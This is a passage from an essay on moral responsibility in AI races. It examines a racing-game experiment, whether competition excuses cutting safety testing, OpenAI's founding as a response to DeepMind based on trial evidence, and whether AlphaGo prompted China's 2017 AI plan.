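The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that people responded to their rival's last move. Among players who were roughly level and had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.9 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe. That would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65%. But in the type of analysis the researchers had planned in advance, which allows for some pairs being riskier overall, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly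 missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Fernández Domingos and Han also warn that these figures do not isolate cause and effect, because each move depends on all of both players' earlier moves.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about a third higher for each step a player was behind. This effect was statistically significant in only one of the two most detailed versions of the analysis. After choosing Unsafe, players who were ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose it again than players who were behind.

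A tested its model carefully and then announced that it was ahead, so B resembles a player who has fallen behind rather than one whose rival has just played Unsafe. The experiment is therefore better evidence that B would copy a reckless A than that B would rush in response to a careful one.

To explain the results, Fernández Domingos and Han built a model of a population in which players tend to copy whichever strategies earn the most. The model has four strategies:

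- *Always Safe* and *Always Unsafe* never change.
- *Conditionally Safe* starts Safe and then copies the rival's last move.
- *Conditionally Antisocial Safe* starts Unsafe and then copies the rival's last move.

When success strongly influences which strategies get copied, Always Unsafe dominates at a maximum risk of 10%, Conditionally Antisocial Safe at 60%, and Conditionally Safe at 90%. The model matched the participants' behaviour best when it included a lot of randomness. So it may explain the overall pattern, but it doesn't show that individual players followed any of these strategies.

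Conditionally Safe does well at 90% because, against an Unsafe rival, it stays half a step behind for the rest of the race, and the loser in this game can never suffer a setback. Coming second in a real AI race wouldn't give this protection, since the winner's disaster could kill the loser too.

The experiment also had no victims, since participants who chose Unsafe risked only their own earnings. We can't tell whether they would have been more careful if strangers had been in danger. They might have been less careful, because someone else would have been harmed. They also played as individuals for a few pounds, while a laboratory has engineers who can object and a reputation to lose. Nobody entered the race partway through, so the experiment did not test how two competitors respond when a third arrives.

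In a follow-up experiment, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had AI language models play the same kind of race in groups of two to five. Unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of players. But this isn't strong evidence against the mathematical models, because some of the AI players recalled the rules well while losing track of the state of the race.

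### Predictable and still free

Even if A could predict B's response perfectly, that would not prove B's claim that the market left it no choice. We can often predict what people will do because we know what they want. If an honest friend finds a wallet, we can be almost sure she will return it, and nobody thinks she was forced to.

The same is true of the teams in the 2013 model. Each could choose complete safety, and the equilibrium only describes what they will do given how much they want to win. In the example with three teams, halving the enmity makes all of them completely safe again, with the same number of competitors, because they care less about losing.

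B would have a better excuse if A had coerced it. Suppose A steals B's customer records and threatens to publish them unless B releases its model within three months. A has used a wrongful threat to get the decision that causes the disaster. B may still be wrong to give in when lives are at stake, but A can't defend itself by saying B chose freely.

Necessity can arise without anyone making a demand. Suppose a cyberattack is shutting down hospitals and only B's half-tested model can repair their systems. If waiting would probably kill more people than an early release, B may be justified in choosing to release the model. If A had launched the cyberattack, A would be responsible for the danger from the early release as well as for the attack.

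Ordinary competition has neither feature. Traders are allowed to take one another's customers, and A doesn't demand that B cut its tests. A would probably prefer B to spend another year on them. Keeping customers also doesn't justify endangering strangers, though saving patients might. B's decision is the kind of informed adult choice the judges in Kennedy's case had in mind.

Suppose A sells its model at a loss to drive B out of business, and B cuts its testing to survive. If that pricing is unfair, A bears more responsibility than if it had merely competed. B is hardly less to blame, since it still had no right to risk other people's lives. Pressure excuses B only if the alternative is so bad, compared with the danger to others, that we could not fairly expect B to accept it. The pressure counts against A if A created it wrongfully, or if A knew how B would respond and went ahead without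 a good enough reason.

A therefore has to be careful about describing the industry as ruthless. If A says that competition forced it to enter, B can say the same about its decision to hurry, and A loses its original defence that B's decision was free.

### A company facing ruin

Some people in the industry will think this underestimates what a company can lose. Suppose B has only one product and will close within a year if it falls behind. Its investors will replace any manager who insists on six months of testing, and its best engineers will leave for A. If other companies will build dangerous systems anyway, B would destroy itself without making anyone safer.

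Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors make this argument more precise. In their model, when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, companies keep racing even though each expects to lose, on average, by reaching artificial general intelligence (AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people). Dziuda explains in the Harris School of Public Policy article that a catastrophe would affect the companies whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win.

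This explains why racing can be in a company's interest, but not why it would be permissible. A haulage company that can survive only if its drivers go without sleep ought to close. Closing would be hard on the staff and owners, but it is still a reasonable alternative, because they can find other work and other investments, whereas the deaths its lorries might cause can't be undone.

B's restraint would also probably achieve something, since rivals in Gan's model slow down at least partly when one lab does. Besides choosing whether to race or close, B can publicly ask for a rule that binds everyone. In Gan's main example, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, while a common rule would stretch this to 69 months. The example assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, which the common rule would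 reduce to about 4%. These figures are illustrative, but they show why a common rule could achieve much more than one company's sacrifice.

Companies have not yet agreed to such a rule. Gan notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, covers safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who both said in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if all their competitors paused too. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. That is a serious obstacle, but a company that lacks assurance that its rivals would pause is still free to pause itself, so it remains responsible for what it does in the meantime.

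Companies have also sometimes declined to race. Google kept its chatbot from the public before OpenAI released ChatGPT, though it hurried afterwards. Google was rich and had no reason to fear ruin, so the example doesn't show that a desperate company would hold back. The experiment helps a little here, because participants chose Safe more than 40% of the time after the first round, although Unsafe paid more in every round and moved them ahead faster. A rival's Unsafe move changed how often participants took risks, but many still played Safe.

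People inside B may have a better excuse than B does. An engineer who signs off on the shortened tests because she would otherwise lose her job, and with it her right to stay in the country, may be under duress even though the company is not. But B's managers put her in that position, so her duress does not excuse them.

If A knows that B is close to ruin, A should expect a more dangerous response than it would from a secure rival. A can still say that B's managers were free to close the company. But the more desperate A knows they are, the less it can count on them to do so, and the better A's reason for making the announcement has to be.

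## OpenAI's founding as a response to DeepMind

In 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory that hoped to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). By 2015 DeepMind was the leading company in AI, and Google could easily afford to run it. Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, thought this gave Google too much power. With several others, they founded a rival laboratory, OpenAI. That put OpenAI in A's position and DeepMind in B's, although OpenAI's founders saw themselves as responding to DeepMind.

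Much of the evidence comes from a lawsuit that Musk, who left OpenAI's board in 2018, filed in 2024. He accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of betraying the charity to which he had given $38 million. He sued for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment (Ruwitch, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*). On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, California, the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had missed the legal deadline for suing. He plans to appeal, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026).

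The verdict therefore does not settle whether OpenAI kept its promises, let alone whether founding it was dangerous. The judge had told the lawyers that the safety of AI was not on trial. But the case made many emails public and required the founders to explain themselves under oath. Many of the witnesses had a stake in the outcome, so the emails they wrote at the time are usually better evidence than their testimony.

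### Someone other than Google

On 25 May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that he thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a nonprofit holding the technology for the world. Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation.

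Musk testified that Google had "all the money, all the computers and all the talent" and that he wanted a "counterpoint" to it, according to ABC News' *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that he also traced OpenAI to an insult from Larry Page, Google's co-founder, who he said had once called him a "specieist", meaning that he unfairly preferred humans to machines. If that is accurate, Musk had some reason to doubt that Page would put people first.

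Altman described a more general worry when he testified that the founders started OpenAI partly because they thought no one person should control AGI, however good that person's intentions (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

In June 2015 Altman sent Musk a plan for a laboratory that would try to create the first general AI and use it to give individuals more power. The plan treated safety as a "first-class requirement" and had five people governing the laboratory. Altman also mentioned a letter about regulating AI, which he thought it best to hold back until the project was under way.

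OpenAI announced itself on 11 December 2015 as a nonprofit research company. Brockman had hoped it would enter the field as a neutral group and get people talking about humanity winning, whoever made the breakthroughs. Musk was more competitive and wanted OpenAI to claim a $1 billion commitment, because $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. He told Altman that the whole point of the announcement was to attract talented people. Many of those people worked for Google or had offers from it.

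### The fight over staff

On the morning OpenAI was announced, Altman told Musk he had just heard that DeepMind would make everyone at OpenAI a huge counteroffer the next day "to try to kill it". He added that DeepMind's people were cornering recruits at a conference. OpenAI had offered each member of its founding team a salary of $175,000. The day after the launch, it raised each salary by $100,000 and asked the team to promise to ignore other offers.

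The most valuable recruit was Ilya Sutskever, a Google researcher who became one of OpenAI's founders. In a deposition quoted in PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*, Musk said that Page, his co-founder Sergey Brin and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis "did everything they could" to keep Sutskever, and that Page stopped speaking to Musk after they failed. In February 2016 Musk told Brockman to raise OpenAI's offers, because OpenAI would either get the best people in the world or "get whipped by Deepmind".

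If Altman's information was right, this is a clear case of triggering. OpenAI's launch gave DeepMind a reason to bid for staff, and DeepMind was free to ignore it. But bidding for staff is ordinary competition and need not make anybody's AI more dangerous. The competition may even have slowed Google down at first, since Google had to replace every researcher who left for OpenAI. Over a longer period, higher salaries probably sped up the field by attracting more talent, though Facebook was bidding too and had verbally offered one of OpenAI's recruits about $1.25 million a year.

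### Whether DeepMind sped up

There is little evidence that OpenAI's founding made DeepMind develop AI faster, or less carefully, before 2022. The best account of Hassabis's reaction comes from Sebastian Mallaby's biography of him, *The Infinity Machine*. According to *Book review*, an online discussion of the biography, Hassabis had hoped to manage the danger by gathering the best developers in one team, a plan people sometimes compared to the Manhattan Project. Altman had used the same comparison for a competing project. Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman heard DeepMind's plans at a meeting of its safety board at SpaceX. In Mallaby's telling, Hassabis was angry because they then used what they had heard to double-cross him.

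This suggests that the founding damaged trust between people who might later have needed to agree on a pause. In the 2013 racing model, safety falls as teams come to care more about beating one another, so such anger could matter a lot. But Mallaby's passage describes only Hassabis's feelings and his lost plan, which aren't evidence that DeepMind ran fewer tests.

Brockman claimed in a 2018 email that Hassabis had created the Partnership on AI, an organisation for cooperation between companies and others, "to steal OpenAI's thunder". This was a rival's guess about Hassabis's motives, but if it was right, OpenAI's founding also made DeepMind compete at looking responsible, which might have done some good.

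The founders also thought they were too weak to frighten Google. Sutskever estimated in July 2017 that Google Brain, another of Google's AI groups, had about 100,000 of the chips used to train AI, while OpenAI had 600. In December 2018 Musk gave OpenAI a 0% chance of being relevant to DeepMind and Google unless it changed dramatically. As late as October 2020, Altman wrote that OpenAI couldn't "hold a candle to DeepMind" without many billions of dollars, in a message listed by Internal Tech Emails, an online archive of company correspondence.

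It is hard to believe that DeepMind spent those years rushing to stay ahead of a laboratory whose own founders thought it was hopelessly behind. Musk and Altman did have reasons to exaggerate how far behind OpenAI was. Earlier in 2018 Musk had wanted it to merge with Tesla, and Altman had an organisation to fund.

The absence of evidence is not very reassuring, however, because the emails come mostly from Musk and OpenAI, who could only guess at what Hassabis and his co-founder Shane Legg told their staff. If DeepMind had dropped a safety project in 2016 because of OpenAI, these emails would probably not mention it. The evidence about Hassabis's later view of the race is better, but it mostly concerns other pressures. According to the summary in TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026), he told Mallaby that competition with China made it difficult to slow down alone.

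OpenAI's later products are a separate matter. OpenAI could not have released ChatGPT in 2022 without being founded, so its founding in 2015 is a but-for cause of whatever Google did in response to ChatGPT. But OpenAI made many decisions in those seven years, and any of them could have gone differently. In 2015 the founders could foresee that they might one day alarm Google, but they could hardly have foreseen that they would do it with a chatbot. OpenAI's responsibility for releasing ChatGPT therefore comes mainly from its decision to release it, rather than from its founding. Musk had left by then, so he is further removed from that decision, and his share of the responsibility depends on what he could expect OpenAI to do without him.

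### A promise to stop competing

By 2018 some people at OpenAI were openly worried about a race. When Musk left the board that year, he spoke to nearly all of the 50 or 60 employees. Joshua Achiam, who was there and is now OpenAI's "chief futurist", testified at the trial that Musk was unhappy with OpenAI's progress in overtaking DeepMind and wanted to go his own way to move faster, according to the Bay Area news outlet Local News Matters. Members of the safety staff asked what would happen if Musk started a race, and Achiam told him that racing to AGI was an "unsafe proposition". Achiam said Musk became defensive and called him a jackass.

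Musk remembered this differently. Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial, reports his testimony that he might have said something friendly like "don't be a jackass", but that he had not called anyone a jackass. She also reports that Musk had told the employees he was worried about DeepMind reaching AGI first. Achiam is not a neutral witness, since he has held OpenAI shares worth more than $10 million and was testifying for OpenAI against a competitor. But Achiam's account fits what Musk was writing at the time. In a January 2018 email, Musk said OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google" and needed immediate and dramatic action.

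Brockman answered that email with a plan to expand, but he also wrote that it "doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and that OpenAI would not destroy the world in a close race. A few months later, OpenAI put a version of this into its Charter, a statement of principles. In the draft that Altman sent Musk on 2 April 2018, OpenAI said it was concerned that the last stage of AGI development might become a race without time for adequate precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

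Few companies promise to stop competing and help a rival. If DeepMind had believed OpenAI's promise to do so, it would have had less reason to fear a desperate race at the end. A laboratory that expects its rival to drop out can take more care in the last two years of the race.

But the promise had large gaps. OpenAI would decide for itself whether another project was safety-conscious enough, and its founders distrusted DeepMind, the most obvious candidate. The promise applied only once another project was close to building AGI, so OpenAI could compete as hard as it liked until then. It also didn't apply if OpenAI was ahead. DeepMind would then have to be the one to stop, and it had made no such promise.

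OpenAI's Charter promised to help the first laboratory to get close to AGI, which could have encouraged DeepMind to hurry in the early years. How much this mattered depends on whether OpenAI meant the promise. In a court declaration reported by Fortune (2025), former OpenAI researcher Todor Markov called the Charter a "smoke screen". Markov had moved to Anthropic, a competitor, and his view of the Charter rested largely on his view of Altman's honesty. The other documents show that at least some of the founders were worried about racing before the Charter came out.

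### What the founders have to answer for

DeepMind was already working on AGI with Google's money, so it might have moved just as fast without OpenAI. The most plausible effect of OpenAI's founding was to end Hassabis's plan for a single team, but even that is doubtful. Facebook had a laboratory as well, and *Book review* attributes the plan's failure to the egos that AI attracted. Keeping all of those people in one organisation would have been hard whatever Altman and Musk did.

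OpenAI gave DeepMind usable research as well as a motive, because it published much of its work in its early years. In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk that DeepMind had used one of OpenAI's algorithms in its work on simulated movement, and had openly acknowledged it. This was a small and fairly harmless case of enabling a rival. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had left OpenAI for Tesla, saw a larger danger in January 2018. He thought Google could copy any advance at once and apply it on a scale OpenAI couldn't afford, so OpenAI might be "making things worse" if it kept publishing without being able to compete.

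DeepMind was about as free to choose as a business ever is, since losing some researchers to OpenAI would not have forced it to close. If it did hurry, it and OpenAI could both be responsible for that.

The founders certainly expected DeepMind to fight for staff, but it is less clear that they expected it to speed up its research. Their emails from 2015 are mostly about whom to hire, how to pay them and who should be in charge. In January 2016, someone whose name the court documents omit warned Musk that publishing AI research might increase the risk to the world. Sutskever conceded that openness could help an unscrupulous group build an unsafe system, and said that OpenAI should share less as it got closer to AGI. For the time being, he thought sharing everything was the right strategy for recruiting. So the founders foresaw at least one way of helping a dangerous rival and accepted it for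 a while because openness helped them hire.

OpenAI's founders don't seem to have intended DeepMind to hurry. If anything, they wanted it to slow down. In February 2018 Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, wrote to Musk that there was little chance of a good future unless somebody slowed Hassabis down, and urged Musk to try. Musk doubted that he could do so meaningfully.

So the main charge against the founders is that they risked other people's safety. Whether they were entitled to do so depends on how bad it would have been to leave AGI to Google, and on whether they were right that nobody could stop its development.

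### Whether rivals were fixed or free

Altman's reason for entering the field was that somebody would build AI whatever he did. Suppose a critic now says that OpenAI made DeepMind hurry, and OpenAI replies that DeepMind hurried by its own choice. OpenAI would then be holding DeepMind responsible for a choice it could have made differently, after treating DeepMind's work as something it could prepare for but not prevent. It would seem to be describing the same company in whichever way suits its argument.

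Altman's position is consistent so far. His email was about humanity, not only Google, and a result can be almost certain even when everyone who might bring it about is free. Suppose, using invented numbers, that twenty groups could build AGI and each independently has a 20% chance of deciding to do it. Any one of them will probably decline, but the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%. If one group promises never to build it, that chance hardly changes. Altman could therefore believe both that AI was coming and that every developer, including his own, could refuse to build it.

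This defence works best when there are many possible builders. With two such groups, the chance that somebody goes ahead is only 36%. But the founders also argued that Google had almost no rivals and held nearly all of the money and talent. The more that was true, the more the future depended on a few people at one company, and the less sense it made to say that nobody could change it. The founders could reply that Google was far ahead in 2015 but others would catch up within twenty years. That is reasonable and probably what they believed. It also means that stopping Google would only have delayed AGI, which raises the question of pace.

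Altman asked whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI. Even if the answer was no, he could still have been wrong to enter the field, because his entry could affect how soon AI arrived and how carefully it was built. We can see how much this matters by assuming that somebody will build AGI and asking only how dangerous it will be.

Let *r* be the risk of a catastrophe if DeepMind builds it without a serious rival, and let *q* be the lower risk if OpenAI builds it with the same amount of time. Let *p* be the chance that OpenAI gets there first, and *h* the extra risk because competition makes the winner hurry. If OpenAI stays out, the risk is *r*. If it enters, the risk is

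(1 − *p*)*r* + *pq* + *h*

Entering makes the world safer only if *p*(*r* − *q*), OpenAI's chance of winning multiplied by how much safer it would be, is greater than *h*, the risk added by the hurry.

Suppose *r* is 20%, *q* is 10% and *p* is 25%. OpenAI's greater care then lowers the risk by 2.5 percentage points. If the race adds 1 point, the total risk falls from 20% to 18.5%, and the founders were right to enter. If the race adds 4 points, the total risk rises to 21.5%. AGI is certain in both cases, so we cannot work out which case we are in from the claim that it "is going to happen anyway".

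OpenAI's founders can therefore treat DeepMind's decision to build as fixed and its pace as free without contradicting themselves. But if DeepMind's pace is free, it can respond to what the founders do, so they have to include *h* in the calculation that is supposed to justify entering. Like A's founders, they can't count their rival's choices in *r* and ignore them in *h*.

OpenAI might instead argue that DeepMind could not have sped up, because in 2015 it was already going as fast as its staff and computers allowed. If true, this would be a good defence, since OpenAI's founding would not have made DeepMind go any faster. It could also be checked, unlike the general claim that AI is inevitable. But OpenAI could not then also argue that DeepMind had freely chosen to speed up, since on this account it had not sped up.

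Game theory offers another way to treat a rival as fixed, because each player in a Nash equilibrium takes the others' strategies as given. When players can see and respond to one another's moves, though, a strategy is a plan that covers different situations, such as "work steadily, but hurry if anyone gets close". An entrant may take that plan as given, even if the rival is entirely free in following it, but may not assume that the rival will keep working steadily after someone gets close. Altman's email is consistent both with taking DeepMind's plan as given and with assuming that DeepMind wouldn't react, and a critic would mostly want to know which he did.

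OpenAI would also have caused some of *h* itself. In February 2016 Musk wanted to give the laboratory a "high sense of urgency" and thought it important to achieve something significant within six to nine months. If that urgency made OpenAI's own systems more dangerous, OpenAI could not excuse the added danger by pointing to DeepMind's free choices.

### The danger of one company in control

The formula leaves out the founders' best argument, because it includes only catastrophes. DeepMind might have built AGI slowly and safely and handed Google's leaders more power than anyone has ever had. People would then have had to live under a dictatorship they never agreed to, even if those leaders were careful. Moving more slowly would not have removed this danger. So the founders could accept that entering the field made an accident slightly more likely and still think that entering was justified,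 just as people sometimes risk a war to avoid being ruled by a foreign power.

They gave this reason years before the trial. In September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk that OpenAI's goal was to make the future good and "avoid an AGI dictatorship", and that they shared his fear that Hassabis could create one. According to the timeline that OpenAI (2024) published with its own selection of emails, Musk wanted a majority of the shares in a planned for-profit company. Sutskever and Brockman were refusing to give him control, and told him that this arrangement could give him absolute control over AGI.

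Within two years of its founding, OpenAI had nearly recreated the danger it was supposed to prevent. Ortutay and O'Brien report Altman's testimony that when the others asked Musk what would happen to his control if he died, he said perhaps it should pass to his children. The others turned him down, which can be read in the founders' favour, but it was a narrow escape that depended on the judgement of a few people whom the public had not chosen.

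The argument also depends on how a second laboratory is supposed to limit the first. In answers he prepared for a magazine in March 2016, Brockman wrote that if many agents had about the same capabilities, they could keep any one bad actor in check. But several laboratories with about the same capabilities are in a close race, the kind that produced careless winners in the 2013 model, so the balance that protects people from a dictator would also be the situation most likely to cause an accident.

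It might not even protect them from a dictator. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, testified as an expert for Musk, whose lawyers paid him $5,000 an hour. According to ABC News, he told the court that the first company to develop AGI would have a very big advantage and would keep pulling further ahead. He also said that the "winner take all" struggle was itself a threat to humanity. If Russell is right about the advantage, a laboratory in second place can't restrain the winner for long. OpenAI would have had to win, and the world would then have had to trust OpenAI instead of Google.

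If he is wrong and the leader's advantage is modest, a second laboratory could serve its purpose without winning. But then it would also have been less dangerous for Google to win, and the founders could have waited to see how Google behaved. Their argument is strongest in the intermediate case, where Google's lead would become permanent unless a rival was already close behind. That may well have been the situation in 2015, but nobody knew, and the possibility was a narrow basis for a decision that affected everyone.

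### What the founders could have tried first

The critics' best argument is that Altman and Musk knowingly took a risk with everybody's safety and hardly tried less dangerous ways to limit Google's power. This argument doesn't require proof that DeepMind hurried. Musk and Hoffman had attended a meeting of DeepMind's safety board, and DeepMind had made safety a formal condition of its sale to Google. They could have built on this by pressing for outsiders to have real authority over any AGI that DeepMind built, and by saying so publicly if Google refused. Altman also chose to publish his letter about regulation after starting the laboratory, whereas somebody who saw entry as a last resort would have published it before.

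The founders could answer that these alternatives were weak. A safety board can't do much if the owner ignores it, and if Musk's account of Page is right, the owner thought worrying about humanity was a kind of prejudice. Governments in 2015 were not going to regulate a technology that did not exist yet. Altman may also have thought officials would take a letter more seriously from people building AI than from people who only worried about it. He did promise Musk that the project would "aggressively support" regulation.

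These are fair points, and the founders understandably gave up on persuading Google. But the points don't show that starting a competitor was better than the weak alternatives. A safety laboratory that built no frontier systems would have given DeepMind much less to race against. OpenAI considered something like this and rejected it in the Charter, arguing that safety and policy work alone would not be enough and that OpenAI had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities.

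The argument for entering can also be repeated indefinitely, because anyone who distrusts the current leaders can make it, and each new laboratory gives the next founders one more company to distrust. Altman thought it would be better if someone other than Google built AGI first. A group of OpenAI's leaders later left to found Anthropic. Musk came to distrust OpenAI and launched a competitor, xAI, in 2023. Before the jury came in, the judge remarked that Musk was "creating a company that is in the exact same space" despite the risks he described. Altman and Musk could not have known who would come next, but they could have noticed that their reason for entering would be just as good for anyone who felt about them as they felt about Google.

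## AlphaGo and China's 2017 AI plan

In March 2016, three months after OpenAI announced its founding, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, four games to one. In May 2017 it won all three games against Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in the Chinese town of Wuzhen. On 20 July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.

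Many people think that AlphaGo's victories led to China's 2017 AI plan. If they did, DeepMind was in A's position and the Chinese government in B's, and DeepMind's program, which could only play Go, made a whole country hurry to develop AI.

The New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan has three stages, in the English version by Creemers, Webster and colleagues (2017), *Full Translation*:

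- By 2020, China should keep pace with the most advanced countries and have a core AI industry worth more than 150 billion yuan.
- By 2025, it should make major breakthroughs in theory and lead the world in some technologies, with a core industry worth more than 400 billion yuan.
- By 2030, it should be the world's main centre of AI innovation, with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion).

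These targets were ambitious. Ding (2018) calculates in *Deciphering China's AI Dream* that meeting the first required the industry to grow about tenfold in three years.

### Who called it a Sputnik moment

Two professors who had advised the Chinese government on AI told the New York Times that Lee Sedol's defeat by AlphaGo had a profound impact on Chinese politicians, and that this "sort of Sputnik moment" opened the way for new funding. The newspaper's report, *Beijing Wants A.I. to Be Made in China by 2030* (2017), does not name them. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957, alarmed Americans founded NASA and spent heavily on science education.

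Kai-Fu Lee gives the best-known version in *AI Superpowers* (2018). He writes that more than 280 million people in China watched the 2016 games, that the country caught an AI "fever" overnight, and that the plan followed less than two months after Ke Jie's defeat. But he also admits that the excitement didn't quite rival the American reaction to Sputnik, and he describes the "Chinese technology community", not the State Council, as fired up. Lee runs a venture capital fund in Beijing, so he stood to gain from the belief that a boom had begun.

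The claim looks better supported than it is, because all five publications rely on the same two professors. The New York Times reported what the professors said, and Quartz, Axios, in *China declares AI war with U.S*, and The Verge, in *China and the US are battling to become the world's first AI* (2017), repeated it, as did Ding the following year. The Verge also gave the professors a somewhat larger role, reporting that they had helped to shape the plan, whereas the New York Times had described them only as people who consulted with the government.

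The professors may have been right, and they probably knew more about officials' reasons than most people who have written on the subject since. But their claim was mainly about politicians' mood and the flow of money, and it doesn't show whether China would have written the plan anyway.

### The order of events

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2015 | State Council issues its "Internet Plus" policy, which includes AI |
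| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol |
| April and May 2016 | Ministries issue three-year and five-year plans for AI and robotics |
| July 2016 | China's leaders decide to draft a national AI plan |
| October 2016 | White House publishes the first of three reports on AI |
| February 2017 | AI joins China's list of scientific "megaprojects" |
| March 2017 | Science minister says officials are drafting the plan |
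| May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie |
| July 2017 | State Council publishes the plan |

The match in Wuzhen came too late to have caused the plan. Li Meng, the deputy science minister, said at a State Council Information Office (2017) briefing the day after publication that a group of senior scientists and engineers had proposed a major AI programme in July 2016. The leadership quickly accepted the idea and decided to draft a plan. Several hundred experts took part, and the final text needed the approval of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's top leaders. Officials could hardly have done all this in the six weeks between Ke Jie's defeat and 8 July, when they finished the document.

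They were also drafting it in public view. On 11 March 2017 the science minister, Wan Gang, told reporters that he expected the plan to appear soon after that month's parliamentary session, as Meng (2017) reported in *Beijing to release national artificial intelligence development plan*. It appeared four months later, so there is no sign that Wuzhen sped up the last stage either. (Ding dates the Wuzhen match to May 2016, which would put it before the decision to draft, but this is a mistake.)

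Lee Sedol's defeat is a much more plausible cause, because it came four months before that decision.

### Caused, brought forward or justified

People who call AlphaGo China's Sputnik moment could mean that it *caused* the plan and China would not have had one otherwise, that it *brought the plan forward*, or that people who already wanted a plan used AlphaGo to *justify* it. DeepMind would be responsible for much more in the first case than in the second, and might be responsible for nothing in the third.

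There is little evidence for the first claim. Ding traces the government's approach to a 2006 science plan, which launched sixteen megaprojects, and lists several documents in which officials had made AI a priority before July 2017. In June 2017, before the July plan was public, the Wilson Center (2017), an American research institute, had already described two national plans that focused on AI.

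One of these was the "Internet Plus" AI plan of May 2016, which carried out a State Council policy from the previous July. Its goal was for China's overall AI technology to keep pace with the rest of the world by 2018.

The State Council set almost the same goal in 2017, but for 2020. On this point its plan allowed more time than the three-year plan it followed, although the earlier plan may simply have been unrealistic.

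According to New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018), the technology companies Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent had invested in AI since well before the plan, mainly because they had a great deal of data and saw ways to profit from it. When officials later named these companies and a fourth, iFlytek, as an AI "national team", they assigned each of them work it was already doing. Investment in Chinese AI start-ups reached a record in 2017. Kai-Fu Lee suggests that investors were responding to the government's call, but New America dates the surge in deals to early that year, months before the plan came out.

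The government also had domestic reasons for the plan that did not depend on AlphaGo's matches. *China’s Plan to ‘Lead’ in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017) points to an ageing population, rising healthcare costs and a science ministry that was losing influence and wanted a new role.

The second claim, that AlphaGo brought the plan forward, has better support. Ding reports that the biggest jump in Chinese internet searches for "artificial intelligence" in 2016 came right after Lee Sedol's defeat. That April, military thinkers held a workshop on what the match meant for command in war. AI was not on the list of fifteen megaprojects that the government announced in July 2016, but officials added it seven months later. AlphaGo is an obvious candidate for what raised its priority.

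The reports the White House published in late 2016 came too late to explain China's decision to start drafting a plan, but they may explain some of what the drafters wrote. An article carried by CNAS (2018), an American think tank, calls the Chinese plan "remarkably similar" to them. Without AlphaGo, supporters of a national plan would still have had a foreign example to point to within months, and probably a persuasive one, since Foreign Policy's *China Is Using America’s Own Plan to Dominate the Future* (2017) describes the reports as predicting a transformation of both the economy and national security.

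People certainly used AlphaGo to justify a plan. *NPC deputy calls for national strategy to develop AI* (Liu, 2017) reports that Lei Jun, the head of the electronics company Xiaomi and a member of China's parliament, cited AlphaGo's success when he called for a national AI strategy in March 2017. Officials were already drafting one. Baidu's head, Robin Li, had asked for a state-backed "China Brain" project in 2015, before AlphaGo had beaten a famous player. In early 2017 the government chose Baidu to lead a national deep learning laboratory. Quartz wrote that the laboratory was clearly modelled on DeepMind, but Li called it a response to his own proposal (Huanqiu, 2017).

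People who already wanted a plan could also have brought it forward by using AlphaGo to persuade officials who would otherwise have waited. Most likely, the 2016 match helped them get a plan sooner, perhaps by some months. Officials did not mention AlphaGo at the July briefing, but that is weak evidence that the match had no such effect, since they had little reason to credit an American company with China's strategy.

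### What DeepMind could have foreseen

If DeepMind made a difference, it did so mostly by triggering China's response. Publishing AlphaGo's method in a scientific journal in January 2016 also enabled others to some extent, and Tencent had a strong Go program of its own within about a year. But the State Council wanted AI for hospitals, factories, policing and missiles, and a method for choosing Go moves was of limited use for most of these. The government's response was also about as free as any response could be, since nobody threatened it and it consulted experts for a year before acting.

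DeepMind had little reason to expect a national AI plan when AlphaGo played Lee Sedol. It could expect enormous interest in East Asia, but no government had published a strategy to catch up with IBM after its computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997.

DeepMind knew far more when Google announced the Wuzhen match in April 2017 than it had before the first match. Hundreds of millions of people in China had watched that first match, and the science minister had said that a national plan was coming. DeepMind could foresee that beating the Chinese champion in China would add to the sense of urgency, though it may not have foreseen how embarrassed the authorities would be. They blocked live coverage at the last minute, and the media scholar Gabriele de Seta reports that the ban also covered written commentary and photographs.

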